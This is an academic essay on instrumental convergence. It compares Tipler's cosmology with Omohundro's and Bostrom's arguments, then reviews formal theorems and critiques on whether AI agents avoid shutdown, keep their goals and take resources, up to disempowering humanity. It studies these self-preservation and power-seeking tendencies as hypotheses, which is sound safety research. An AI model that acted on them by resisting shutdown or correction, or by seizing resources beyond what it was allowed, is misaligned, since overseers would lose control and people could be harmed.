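*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) explains these goals with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. A saw has to be hard only because somebody wants to cut wood with it. Similarly, an AI system needs resources or continued existence only because of the end people have imposed on it and how long it has to pursue that end. Fourie concludes that instrumental goals are features to manage rather than faults that engineers can eliminate. This seems right, since even the Friday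 machine needs to stay on until Friday. But the example also suggests that designers have considerable influence over how far such goals extend.

### How this differs from Tipler's argument

Tipler's and Bostrom's arguments both lead to a far future in which something spreads from one planet and uses almost everything it meets, but the arguments differ on where the desire to survive comes from. In Tipler's probe argument, it comes from natural selection, which can make survival a final goal. An animal doesn't stop wanting to live when it finishes a job. For Omohundro and Bostrom, survival can be purely a means to another goal, so their argument covers machines that never evolved, but a small change to that goal can remove the reason to survive.

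Tipler attributes the desire to survive and acquire resources to every intelligent species. Omohundro attributes it to almost any system with a goal, apart from "perverse" cases such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off. Bostrom says only that many agents will have it. His account of expansion is mainly about an agent without rivals, whereas Hanson's colonists hurry because they have rivals.

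Omohundro and Bostrom also differ from Tipler over whether an intelligence could lack the desire to survive. Omohundro thinks careful designers could counteract the drives, and Bostrom's reason for survival doesn't apply to an agent whose goal lies entirely in the present. In Tipler's theory, a particular species might lack the desire and die out, but the laws of physics guarantee that life as a whole will continue.

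Tipler also goes further than Bostrom in his claims about how long life must last and how much it will take. In *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, he says that future life will be able to "engulf the entire Universe" by controlling the universe's acceleration. Bostrom treats the acceleration as a limit that no agent can overcome. Bostrom's agent would take all the resources it could reach, but it might want to exist only until it had finished with them.

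The two arguments also differ about what survives. Tipler accepts the survival of intelligence in almost any form, and in 1980 he urged people to accept intelligent machines as their heirs, whereas a paperclip maximizer would accept only heirs that shared its goal of making paperclips.

### Tipler's forecast for AI

Tipler expects AI systems to spread through space much as Bostrom fears, but he welcomes it. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, Tipler (2015) argues that the Sun will one day destroy the Earth and that no animal can live away from the Earth, so AIs will have to colonize space instead of us. He predicted that programmers would solve the problem of human-level AI within about twenty years, before people had founded colonies on the Moon or Mars. The AIs would settle the planets or "perhaps, take the planets apart". People could join them only as "human downloads", copies of human minds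 that run on computers. In *But We Shall All Be Changed*, Tipler (2009) had already written that AIs and downloads would "engulf the universe, and live forever".

The Darwinian premise gives AIs no reason to do this. Downloads might keep a human desire to live, although Bostrom warns that copying a mind or enhancing it later could easily corrupt its values. Tipler relies on physics for AIs. In an exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, published in Terasem Journals, he said that the laws of physics would "keep them in line", but added that the same laws would require the machines to take over the universe and increase their power without limit.

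Kurzweil also expected intelligence to fill the matter around us and then spread outwards. He thought transforming the universe might take a few centuries if engineers found a way around the speed of light, perhaps through wormholes (hypothetical shortcuts through space), and billions of years if they didn't. Tipler replied that these suggestions contradicted known physics and that his own book described a way to transform the universe within relativity.

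Tipler defended his optimism about AI in a 2012 journal symposium on the singularity, a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, counted him among about four of the 26 contributors who wholeheartedly believed that a singularity was likely. Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, said that the laws of physics make it inevitable. Three years earlier, he had "grave doubts" that humanity would develop the necessary technology, because too few students were choosing physics and birth rates were falling.

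He also claimed that "there is an ethical system built into science and rationality itself", which would prevent AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so". The last phrase is puzzling, because if ethics were part of being rational, a rational AI would presumably not wish to destroy humanity.

This contradicts the orthogonality thesis, because it means a fully rational machine could not care only about paperclips. Bostrom answers this kind of objection by defining intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Even if some moral facts would motivate any fully rational being, a machine might plan brilliantly without being fully rational.

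Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging his dental appointments for Tuesdays. So even if Tipler is right about ethics and rationality, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would still be possible. To rule it out, Tipler would have to show that nobody can plan that well without also being ethical.

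In 2015, Tipler offered some evidence that AIs would be peaceful. He cited the psychologist Steven Pinker's work on the decline of violence, and said that violence falls as civilization advances because science depends on the free and peaceful exchange of ideas. He thought AIs would have no tribal past to make them violent, and could not adapt to space without a scientist's non-violent attitude.

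But science doesn't always need peace or openness. The physicists who built the atomic bomb worked in secret during a war. A machine that could copy itself might also do all its research with its copies, and so not need to keep any other researchers alive. Tipler may be right that AIs without a tribal past would not hate anyone, but Omohundro's chess robot resists the engineer because it wants to go on playing chess, not because it hates him. And if AIs don't inherit our violence because they didn't evolve as we did, they don't inherit our desire to survive either, so Tipler needs some other reason to expect them to colonize space.

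### Would they leave the Earth alone?

Tipler also says there is "no reason to fear" AIs because they won't need anything of ours. He argues that people are adapted to a thin shell of oxygen around a small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into, so they will leave the Earth and "never look back". He compares this to the East African Rift Valley, where humanity began and which he calls a terrible desert. He writes that almost all of us left, and asks, "Does anyone want to go back?" But millions of people live there, and Kenya gets much of its electricity from the hot steam underground. A species can spread a long way without giving up the place it came from, and the sphere of machinery that Bostrom describes has the home planet at its centre.

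Tipler's argument works better for some machines than for others. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light. A civilization that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for us and lose almost no sunlight, so a machine with a bounded goal and a slight concern for people might well leave one. But a machine whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would still gain from the $2 \times 10^{27}$ clips it could make from the Earth, however many it had made elsewhere, so it would use up the Earth and then continue with the rest of the universe.

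The machine would also have to start on Earth. It would need factories, fuel and launch sites here before it could use asteroids or other stars, and the people most able to stop it would be here too. Bostrom remarks that human beings might be threats to such a machine and are certainly physical resources. People might no longer be a threat once the machine had spread to other stars, but it might already have acted against us by then.

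AIs have even less reason to spare the Earth in Tipler's cosmology, since he assumes in his Limited Resources Argument that no species ever stops expanding. In his 2015 essay, he mentions only one danger to the Earth, the Sun, and writes that when the end is near, any human who doesn't want to die will have to become a download. But by his 1980 estimate, even slow probes could fill the galaxy in about 300 million years, so the AIs could run short of planets to take apart billions of years before the Sun threatened the Earth.

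## Mathematical models of agents that avoid shutdown and take resources

A mathematical reply soon followed Tipler's prediction that AIs would leave the Earth alone. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a simple model of an agent and proved that it would take resources from places it didn't care about. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that for most goals, in a special sense of "most", the best plan avoids shutdown. Both papers were meant to make the informal argument of Omohundro and Bostrom more rigorous. The first theorem supports the part about resources and the second the part about shutdown, and neither theorem implies the other.

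### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a fixed number of regions, which might stand for rooms, planets or galaxies. Each region is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state.

The agent has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. With more resources, it has more actions to choose from, and some actions add new resources to the pool. A resource can be matter, energy or a technology. The model can include space travel by giving the agent no effect on a distant region until it has spent the resources the journey requires.

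The agent scores each region by its final state, $s_i$, and adds up the scores:

$$U = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent knows what every action will do, and it picks the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources the agent puts in and produces extra. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. An agent indifferent to what happens in the region never has a reason to refuse a cheap lunch, since extra resources can't lower its score. If it can use the extra resources to do better elsewhere, it will always want one.

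To put this exactly, let $u$ be the highest score the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from region $i$. Let $b$ be a plan for those other regions that uses what a cheap lunch in region $i$ supplies. If the agent is indifferent to region $i$, then

$$U(b) > u \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every best plan takes resources from region } i$$

The proof uses the fact that region $i$ adds the same amount $c$ to the total whatever happens in it. A plan that takes nothing from the region scores at most $u + c$, but the agent could score $U(b) + c$, which is more, so no such plan can be the best.

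Now suppose the agent does care about the region, and let $\Delta u_i$ be the gap between the best and worst scores the region could have. The agent will still take resources from it if

$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_i$$

So some concern for a region does not protect it if the agent has enough to gain elsewhere.

The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something, possibly very little. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use an example to show an agent taking almost everything.

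### A universe made of bits

In their example, each region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which yields a unit of energy and ruins the bit for good. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by how much it cares about each region.

Suppose the agent's home region has four bits, all 0, and the agent gets one point for each bit it turns into a 1. It is indifferent to a neighbouring region, whose four bits are all 1. Using only its own region, the agent can burn two bits for the energy to flip the other two, scoring 2. If it burns the neighbouring region's four bits instead, it can flip all four of its own and score 4. The best plan therefore takes everything from the neighbouring region.

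If the agent gave each of the neighbours' 1s a value of $w$ points, the gap between the best and worst scores for their region would be $4w$. By the second condition, the agent would still take resources from them if $4 > 2 + 4w$, that is, if $w$ is less than a half. If $w$ is more than a half, it would leave them alone, but only because their bits are already the 1s it values. If they had four 0s and wanted to keep them, the agent would burn or flip them all, however much it cared about the region.

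Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this for regions of any size. An agent that is indifferent to a region burns all of the region's bits, or all but one, provided the other regions contain at least that many 0s. An agent that cares about the region leaves at most one 0 in it. They conclude that human wishes would be unlikely to survive in either case, because an agent that valued our region would probably value the wrong things about it.

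The condition about the 0s matters because if the home region had only two left to flip, the agent would burn two of the neighbours' bits and have no use for the others, like the machine that wants a million paperclips. The agent also has no deadline and doesn't discount, because only the final state counts. The example therefore describes an agent much like the machine that wants as many paperclips as possible.

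The model leaves out distance, which limits how well it represents a civilization taking galaxies. Energy from one region is available in every other region at the next step. This simplification hardly matters for an agent that wants paperclips everywhere, since it can use each galaxy's iron on the spot. But Bostrom's agent that cares only about its home planet would have to bring back the resources, or at least some benefit from them. The formal definition of a cheap lunch also requires the agent to get its resources back at every step. A voyage that burns fuel now and recovers it centuries later would qualify only if the whole voyage counted as one step. Tarsney objects more generally that a theorem with such particular rules can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

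The model also has little to do with survival. The agent is outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in the universe can destroy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they could represent death only crudely, for example by giving some region a state in which the agent's actions stop having any effect. Every plan in the model must end with the agent halting. Such an agent can want every bit it can use without wanting to exist after it has finished.

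### The reply to Tipler

Tipler argued that AIs would ignore the Earth because space has far more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that even with more energy available elsewhere, an indifferent agent would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded. They point out that people already get a surplus from it with much poorer technology, and estimate that a square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and holds about $10^8$ joules in living things and their remains.

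This seems right about an indifferent agent, but the same figures suggest that very little concern might be enough to protect the biosphere. All the biomass on land holds about as much energy as the Sun emits in 40 microseconds. For an agent that already had the Sun, $U(b)$ would exceed $u$ by very little, and even a small $\Delta u_i$ could outweigh the difference. The agent would still have to care about the right thing, and a machine that could use iron would gain far more from the rest of the planet than from the biomass.

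Other writers had suggested that intelligent machines would be ethical because cooperation would benefit them. An agent in the model trades with its neighbours only while it gains more by trading than by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the gains from trade would not restrain a machine much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

### States, rewards and a formula for power

Turner and colleagues use a standard model from reinforcement learning, a method of training a system by rewarding it for what it does. The agent moves one step at a time between a finite number of states. Each state has a reward, a number that represents how much the agent's goal favours being there. A list of the rewards for all the states, called a reward function, therefore stands for a goal. If the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, the total value is

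$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues call it the discount rate, although a higher $\gamma$ means a more patient agent. Discounting by 3% per step corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.97.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they ask how well an agent that starts there could do on average if someone gave it a goal at random. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the value of the best plan from state $s$ under the reward function $R$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over reward functions. Then

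$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, so power doesn't grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave, such as shutdown, has a power of 1/2, the average reward. This is above zero because some goals reward being off. If the agent can stay in a state or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With a choice of $n$ states to stay in, the power is $n/(n+1)$.

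### One goal in six

Suppose an agent can choose among six end states, one of which is shutdown. If the rewards for all six come independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. A patient agent would therefore avoid shutdown for five goals in six, even if it had no fear of death, because another end state would have a higher reward.

Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" to mean most rearrangements of a given set of rewards among states. For example, six different rewards can be assigned to six states, one of which is shutdown, in 720 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 120 of them, and some other state gets it in the remaining 600.

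The theorems extend this idea to many larger environments. If one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The result about shutdown covers an agent with $\gamma = 1$, which cares only about its average reward in the long run. If the agent could stay in some other state instead of shutting down, at least as many rearrangements favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutdown.

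How often an agent prefers shutdown depends heavily on its patience, which is set by the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose shutdown is one step away and the other five end states are at the end of a corridor. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ values only its next state, so it compares shutdown with the corridor and prefers shutdown for half of all goals. With $\gamma$ close to 1, it compares all six end states and prefers shutdown for about one goal in six.

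Avoiding shutdown now is also different from wanting to survive forever. Consider a version of the video game Pac-Man that gives rewards for the different ways the game can end instead of the usual score. For most reward functions, the best move is to avoid the nearest ghost, because the player can then reach some other ending later. The player stays alive in order to choose an ending, so the example supports only the claim that an agent wants to survive for now.

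An agent doesn't always do best by seeking power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move towards less power is best for two thirds of goals. This can happen because power depends on how well the agent could do on average across goals, not on how often each move is best.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, but they prove nothing about resources. They also caution that their theorems don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power, since the theorems cover only agents that act perfectly in a world they can fully observe.

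### Agents that come out of training

Turner later came to regard perfect agents as a misleading way to think about AI safety. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced perfection with a weaker condition that they call retargetability. Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and he values these at 10, 5 and 0. Swapping the values of death and either fruit makes him prefer to live. Each assignment of values that favours death therefore corresponds to two that favour survival, so death is best in two of the six possible assignments.

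The same counting works for any decision procedure that can be redirected in this way. If every setting that leads to death has $n$ rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two of these coincide, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The agent doesn't have to maximize anything; it could, for example, take a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and die only if the number is 1. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that chooses death whatever its settings.

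Turner and Tadepalli apply this to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never finds its way out of the first room, so no change in the rewards could train it to leave. Go-Explore, a better algorithm, explores well enough that different rewards can lead it to very different places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be easier to redirect and will produce agents with a stronger tendency to keep their options open. They also acknowledge that a trained agent may not pursue reward at all, because reward changes the agent during training without necessarily becoming its goal.

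*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines which goals are consistent with an agent's training. In a video game called CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals consistent with its training.

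Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a random one of the goals compatible with its training. They then put it in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and let it choose whether to shut down. Training doesn't determine the rewards in these new states, so rearranging those rewards gives another compatible goal. If the agent is patient enough and there are $n$ states it can keep returning to, it avoids shutdown for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals, or at least five in six when there are five such states.

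This resembles the earlier result, but the two models treat shutdown differently. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent whose goal rewards being off keeps receiving that reward forever, whereas in Krakovna and Kramar's it receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, staying in a state forever is worth about 100 times its reward. If the rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent could go straight to any of five other states and stay there, shutdown would be best for only about one goal in 60 billion. The strength of the result therefore depends heavily on how the modeller represents being off.

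### What would help and what an agent will do

Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain things, such as money, would help achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he writes that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

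Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' result about avoiding shutdown does not show that agents would seize resources, and that power in their sense only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals. An agent could seek that kind of power in order to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. Keeping options open might not lead to conquest either. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

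This seems correct, and it leaves little support for the conjecture about resources. It doesn't affect Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem in the same way, because that theorem is directly about resources. Their model can also represent scruples like Thorstad's about the bank, since an agent can value a region just as it is. Such an agent will leave the region alone if any change there would lose more value than the agent could gain elsewhere. The theorem gives a condition under which an agent will take what would help it, but it doesn't establish how many agents meet that condition.

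### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the counting argument can be made to favor harmless behavior. He imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states, doing something like counting sheep, but can never leave. In the example with six end states, replacing shutdown with 95 Dreamland states would make some part of Dreamland the best choice for 95 goals in 100. The same would happen in Krakovna and Kramar's model, because the agent can keep returning to the states in Dreamland.

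Accepting this conclusion means accepting that most agents are easy to make harmless. The alternative is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it gives up the method of counting states, because if it doesn't matter how many states Dreamland has, it shouldn't matter that shutdown is only one state.

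The reply seems right to me about real goals, and the cost is as high as Thorstad says.

A machine whose goal is paperclips gets none from any of the sheep, so all of Dreamland is a single state for that goal. But we can work that out only if we know the machine's goal, and the five other end states might be equivalent for that goal too. One could still reasonably argue, as Omohundro does, that people mostly give machines goals about the outside world and that a machine can do little about the outside world when it is off, but counting states adds little to that argument.

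The result about regions still holds with Dreamland included, because it doesn't depend on counting states or goals. An agent that was indifferent to Dreamland and had a use for energy would burn Dreamland to get it. An agent that cared only about Dreamland would take resources from everywhere else if they helped it count more sheep.

### Rearranged goals and actual ones

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's goals reveals much about what the agent will do. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values only the first. A crime would rank highest in 18 of the 24 possible rearrangements of his values. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that proportion but not make him more likely to commit one. His upbringing and his ability to learn what matters shaped his values, so they are not random, and he expects the same of an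 intelligent machine with reasonably good training.

Krakovna and Kramar answer part of this objection by considering only goals that fit the training. But they still assume that the agent picks one of those goals at random, and Thorstad disputes that assumption. Their own example gives some reason to doubt it. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level, as it had throughout its training, rather than doing something arbitrary. An agent might carry over a habit of accepting shutdown in the same way, or a habit of resisting it.

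Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem applies to a single agent with a single goal and establishes what that agent will do when the theorem's conditions hold. Its weak point is the assumption that the agent cares little about the region where people live. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that we already knew how such an agent would behave, comparing it to the way he grinds coffee beans every morning because he cares little for them. Designers choose how much weight the agent gives to each region, and an agent that gave ours a large weight would bring resources to us from elsewhere.

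The bits example shows why a large weight might not be enough, since neighbours who want 0s will get 1s. Thorstad answers that machines might learn what people want, and that the theorem gives no reason to think they won't. He is right that this needs separate evidence about how training shapes the goals of actual systems.

He also suggests limiting how much utility an agent can get, so that it gains less by taking resources from one region to improve another. A limit alone would not be enough, because the model is finite, so the agent's score already has an upper limit, and the agent still uses up its neighbours' last bits to flip its own. The limit would have to be low enough for the agent to run out of uses for resources while most of the universe was still untouched.

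## What decision theory predicts for agents with randomly chosen goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved their theorem for a universe divided into regions, and Turner and colleagues proved theirs for an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. Two philosophers have since tried to use fewer assumptions, asking what we can predict about an agent's choices if we know that it is rational but know nothing about its goals.

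Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney both model our ignorance of an agent's goals by choosing the goals at random. They assume the agent does whatever serves those goals best, then ask which choices are most common. Gallow finds no general tendency to choose survival, but Tarsney finds that the agent is more likely than not to choose it, at least if it can survive without sacrificing anything.

### Drawing desires at random

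In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Gallow assigns each way the world might turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. The numbers are independent, have the same expected value, and are distributed symmetrically around it. Sia then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

If Sia has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. If all of Sia's desires were reversed, so that it disliked each thing as much as it had liked it before, its preference between the two options would reverse too. The reversed desires were just as likely to be chosen as the originals. So if someone offers Sia a single game of Russian roulette, it is as likely to pull the trigger as to put the gun down.

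With three or more options, the odds can differ. Suppose that Sia must open one of three doors. The first leads to one particular room. The second leads to either of two rooms, with equal chances, and the third to any of a hundred. No room lies behind more than one door. The expected utility of a door is an average over the rooms behind it, and averages of many numbers tend to fall near the middle. If $\sigma$ is the spread (standard deviation) of Sia's desires for single rooms, and $p_i$ is the chance of reaching room $i$ through a given door, the spread for that door is

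$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This comes to $\sigma$ for the first door, $0.71\sigma$ for the second and $0.1\sigma$ for the third. The first door is therefore the most likely to be very good or very bad, and Sia opens it only when it is the best of the three. If the desires follow a bell curve, Sia chooses the first door about 40% of the time, the second 35% and the third 25%. Gallow calls this a bias towards choices that leave less up to chance.

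The bias is limited. The third door is worth almost exactly the average, so Sia chooses it whenever the other two are both worse than average, which happens a quarter of the time. Gallow proves that in a decision with $n$ options, Sia chooses each option with a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$, if no two options can lead to the same outcome.

This bias has no obvious connection with survival or resources. Gallow points out that a highly disruptive newcomer might leave more up to chance by staying alive than by dying. A more intelligent Sia would also make choices that the present Sia can't foresee, so the bias gives it a slight reason not to become more intelligent.

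### Keeping desires and keeping options

Gallow's second bias is toward keeping one's present desires, as Bostrom predicted. Suppose that Sia will end up with either an apple or a banana. If it keeps its present desires, it will take whichever it prefers. If it changes them, the new desires will make it take the apple. Sia might also care about the change itself, so there are three possible results: an apple with the old desires, a banana with the old desires, and an apple with the new ones. If the values Sia assigns to these results come from the same distribution, each is the best a third of the time. Sia can get either of the first two by keeping its desires, so it keeps them two times in three.

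Some decisions favour a change of desires. If Sia wants only to press the left-hand button as often as possible, and pressing the right-hand button would give it a lasting obsession with the left, it loses little by pressing the right. In Gallow's own version, each button makes Sia want only to press the other one, so an agent that loves the left button does best by changing its desires. But he thinks the bias towards keeping desires will appear in a great many decisions.

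The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a new prize every day for a thousand days. Each day it can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait. Sia almost always waits on the first day, because the first prize is its favourite only one time in a thousand.

If taking a prize also ended Sia's life, Sia would nearly always want to survive the first day, but would want to reach the last day only one time in a thousand. On average, it would live for about 500 days. So this bias strongly supports the claim that an agent wants to survive for now, but hardly supports the claim that it wants to survive indefinitely.

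The bias does not always favour safety, either. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can play Russian roulette repeatedly. Each time it survives, it can stop or pull the trigger again. If it can pull the trigger up to ten times, it has eleven possible plans, and only one of them involves never pulling the trigger. If Sia is equally likely to adopt any of these plans and sticks to the one it adopts, it has a 10 in 11 chance of pulling the trigger at least once, and about a 47% chance of surviving the game.

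The example shows that keeping choices open differs from staying alive, but it is rather contrived, because only an agent that risks its life gets further decisions in the game. Usually an agent has to be alive to have choices. If Sia could either switch itself off or stay on and pick one of nine projects, it would stay on nine times in ten, by the same reasoning as for the prizes. One critic objected that Gallow's one-off decisions are irrelevant, since instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later. Gallow replied that he had started with easy cases and then extended the results to sequences of decisions. The extension seems to give survival more support than his overall verdict suggests.

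Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. Even if Sia were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might be unlikely to do either. This is a fair point, but a risk can be serious without being likely. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

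### Power as a wider range of possibilities

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about random goals than Gallow does. The values of different outcomes don't have to be independent, but any assignment of values to outcomes must be as likely as the same values in a different order. No kind of goal is ruled out in advance, and the chance that the agent values every outcome equally is zero, because such an agent would have no goals.

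He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent must choose between two positions, one of which ranks higher by some measure, such as power. The measure is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

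Tarsney treats power as the ability to influence how probable different outcomes are. On his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers everything the other does and something else. For example, a key ring that opens rooms 1, 2 and 3 gives more power than one that opens only rooms 1 and 2. An agent with randomly chosen goals likes room 3 best a third of the time, and then it takes the larger ring. Otherwise both rings open its favourite room, so it tosses a coin. Overall, it takes the larger ring two times in three, so this kind of power is strictly convergent.

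A more demanding definition of power requires the better position to extend the agent's possibilities in every direction. Suppose an agent can aim at any of three outcomes, and gets the one it aims at half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. With more money, it could raise its chance of success to 60%, whichever outcome it aimed at. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would want the money, so power in this sense is absolutely convergent. Such an agent would also accept a small enough risk to get the money.

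Tarsney also gives two looser definitions, which compare only how wide a range of outcomes an agent can bring about, regardless of which outcomes they are. They let us compare having keys to rooms 4, 5 and 6 with having keys to rooms 1 and 2, but they give a weaker prediction. Loosened this way, the first definition becomes only weakly convergent and the second becomes strictly convergent.

Survival counts as power on this account because an agent could get whatever it would get by dying if it survived and did nothing, and a living agent usually has other options too. Information is similar, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can always ignore it. Tarsney is more tentative about resources, since it takes some idealization to suppose that money or energy would help with every possible goal.

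Much of the disagreement with Gallow depends on whether being dead is the same outcome as being alive and doing nothing. If Sia cares about the difference, survival no longer includes everything that death offers, and the two can't be ranked using the simplest definition. Tarsney's remarks about agents that care how they achieve things suggest that an agent whose preferences are unknown is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as averse to it, so the usefulness of power might still make it more likely to seek power than avoid it. A living agent can also usually choose to die later, while a dead one can't come back. This seems to me a good reason to expect a random agent to lean towards survival when it doesn't have to give up anything to survive. But every decision tree in Tarsney's model contains a finite number of choices, so none of his results is about an agent that goes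 on choosing forever.

### Where power gives no answer

Most real choices add some options and remove others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with randomly chosen goals will do. His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the other position, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, so that outcome has a 1/4 chance and the others have a 1/12 chance each.

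An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 is easy to please. It would rather eliminate the bad outcome, for a score of 1, than boost a good one, for a score of 11/12. An agent that values only one outcome is hard to please. It would rather boost that outcome, for a score of 1/4, than eliminate a worthless one, for a score of 1/9. Tarsney's assumptions about random goals allow both kinds of goal but don't determine which is more common. We therefore can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing whether the process that produced its goals tends to make agents easy to please.

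The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The agent could then get its favourite outcome, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, and most agents would want it unless their prospects were already very good or they stood to lose a great deal by seeking it. Convergence might predict relatively little in a world of many powerful rivals, where no agent can hope for that much power and seeking power is dangerous.

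### Is control of the reachable universe such a case?

Control of the reachable universe is about as much power as known physics allows. Whether that power is nearly absolute depends on the agent's goals. For an agent that cares only about its own planet, controlling the planet is already close to absolute power, and controlling other galaxies adds little except some protection. An agent whose goals cover the whole observable universe would still have no influence over most of its galaxies. The best case for gaining nearly absolute power by expanding is an agent that cares about everything within reach and nothing beyond it.

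Random goals suit this case unusually well. If outcomes specify the position of every star, two that differ only in the position of one star in the Virgo cluster are likely to differ in value as much as two with nothing in common. This follows from Tarsney's assumption that values are equally likely in any order, and from Gallow's assumption that they are independent. A random agent therefore cares about distant matter from the start. Nearly all the goals that people have or would give to a machine don't depend on how distant stars are arranged, as when someone wants a cup of coffee.

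The result about near-absolute power is a good reason to think that an agent with randomly chosen goals would want the reachable universe if it could get it easily. It is a much weaker reason to think that an agent that wants coffee, or even a million paperclips, would want it too. An agent that discounts the future even slightly would also, at the outset, give very little weight to galaxies that take billions of years to reach.

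An agent can also seek power without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they will accept whatever toppings anyone suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which seems likely if two civilizations with random goals reach the same galaxy.

### The timing problem

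If an agent values survival only as a means to a goal, it has a reason to go on surviving only while it keeps that goal. Bostrom expects it to keep the goal, and Gallow's second bias supports him. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that rationality doesn't require this. They separate means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by dropping a goal, because once it has dropped the goal, it no longer has an end that it is failing to pursue.

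Their example is Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines when a friend offers her cake. She hasn't failed at anything, because by then she no longer has the goal.

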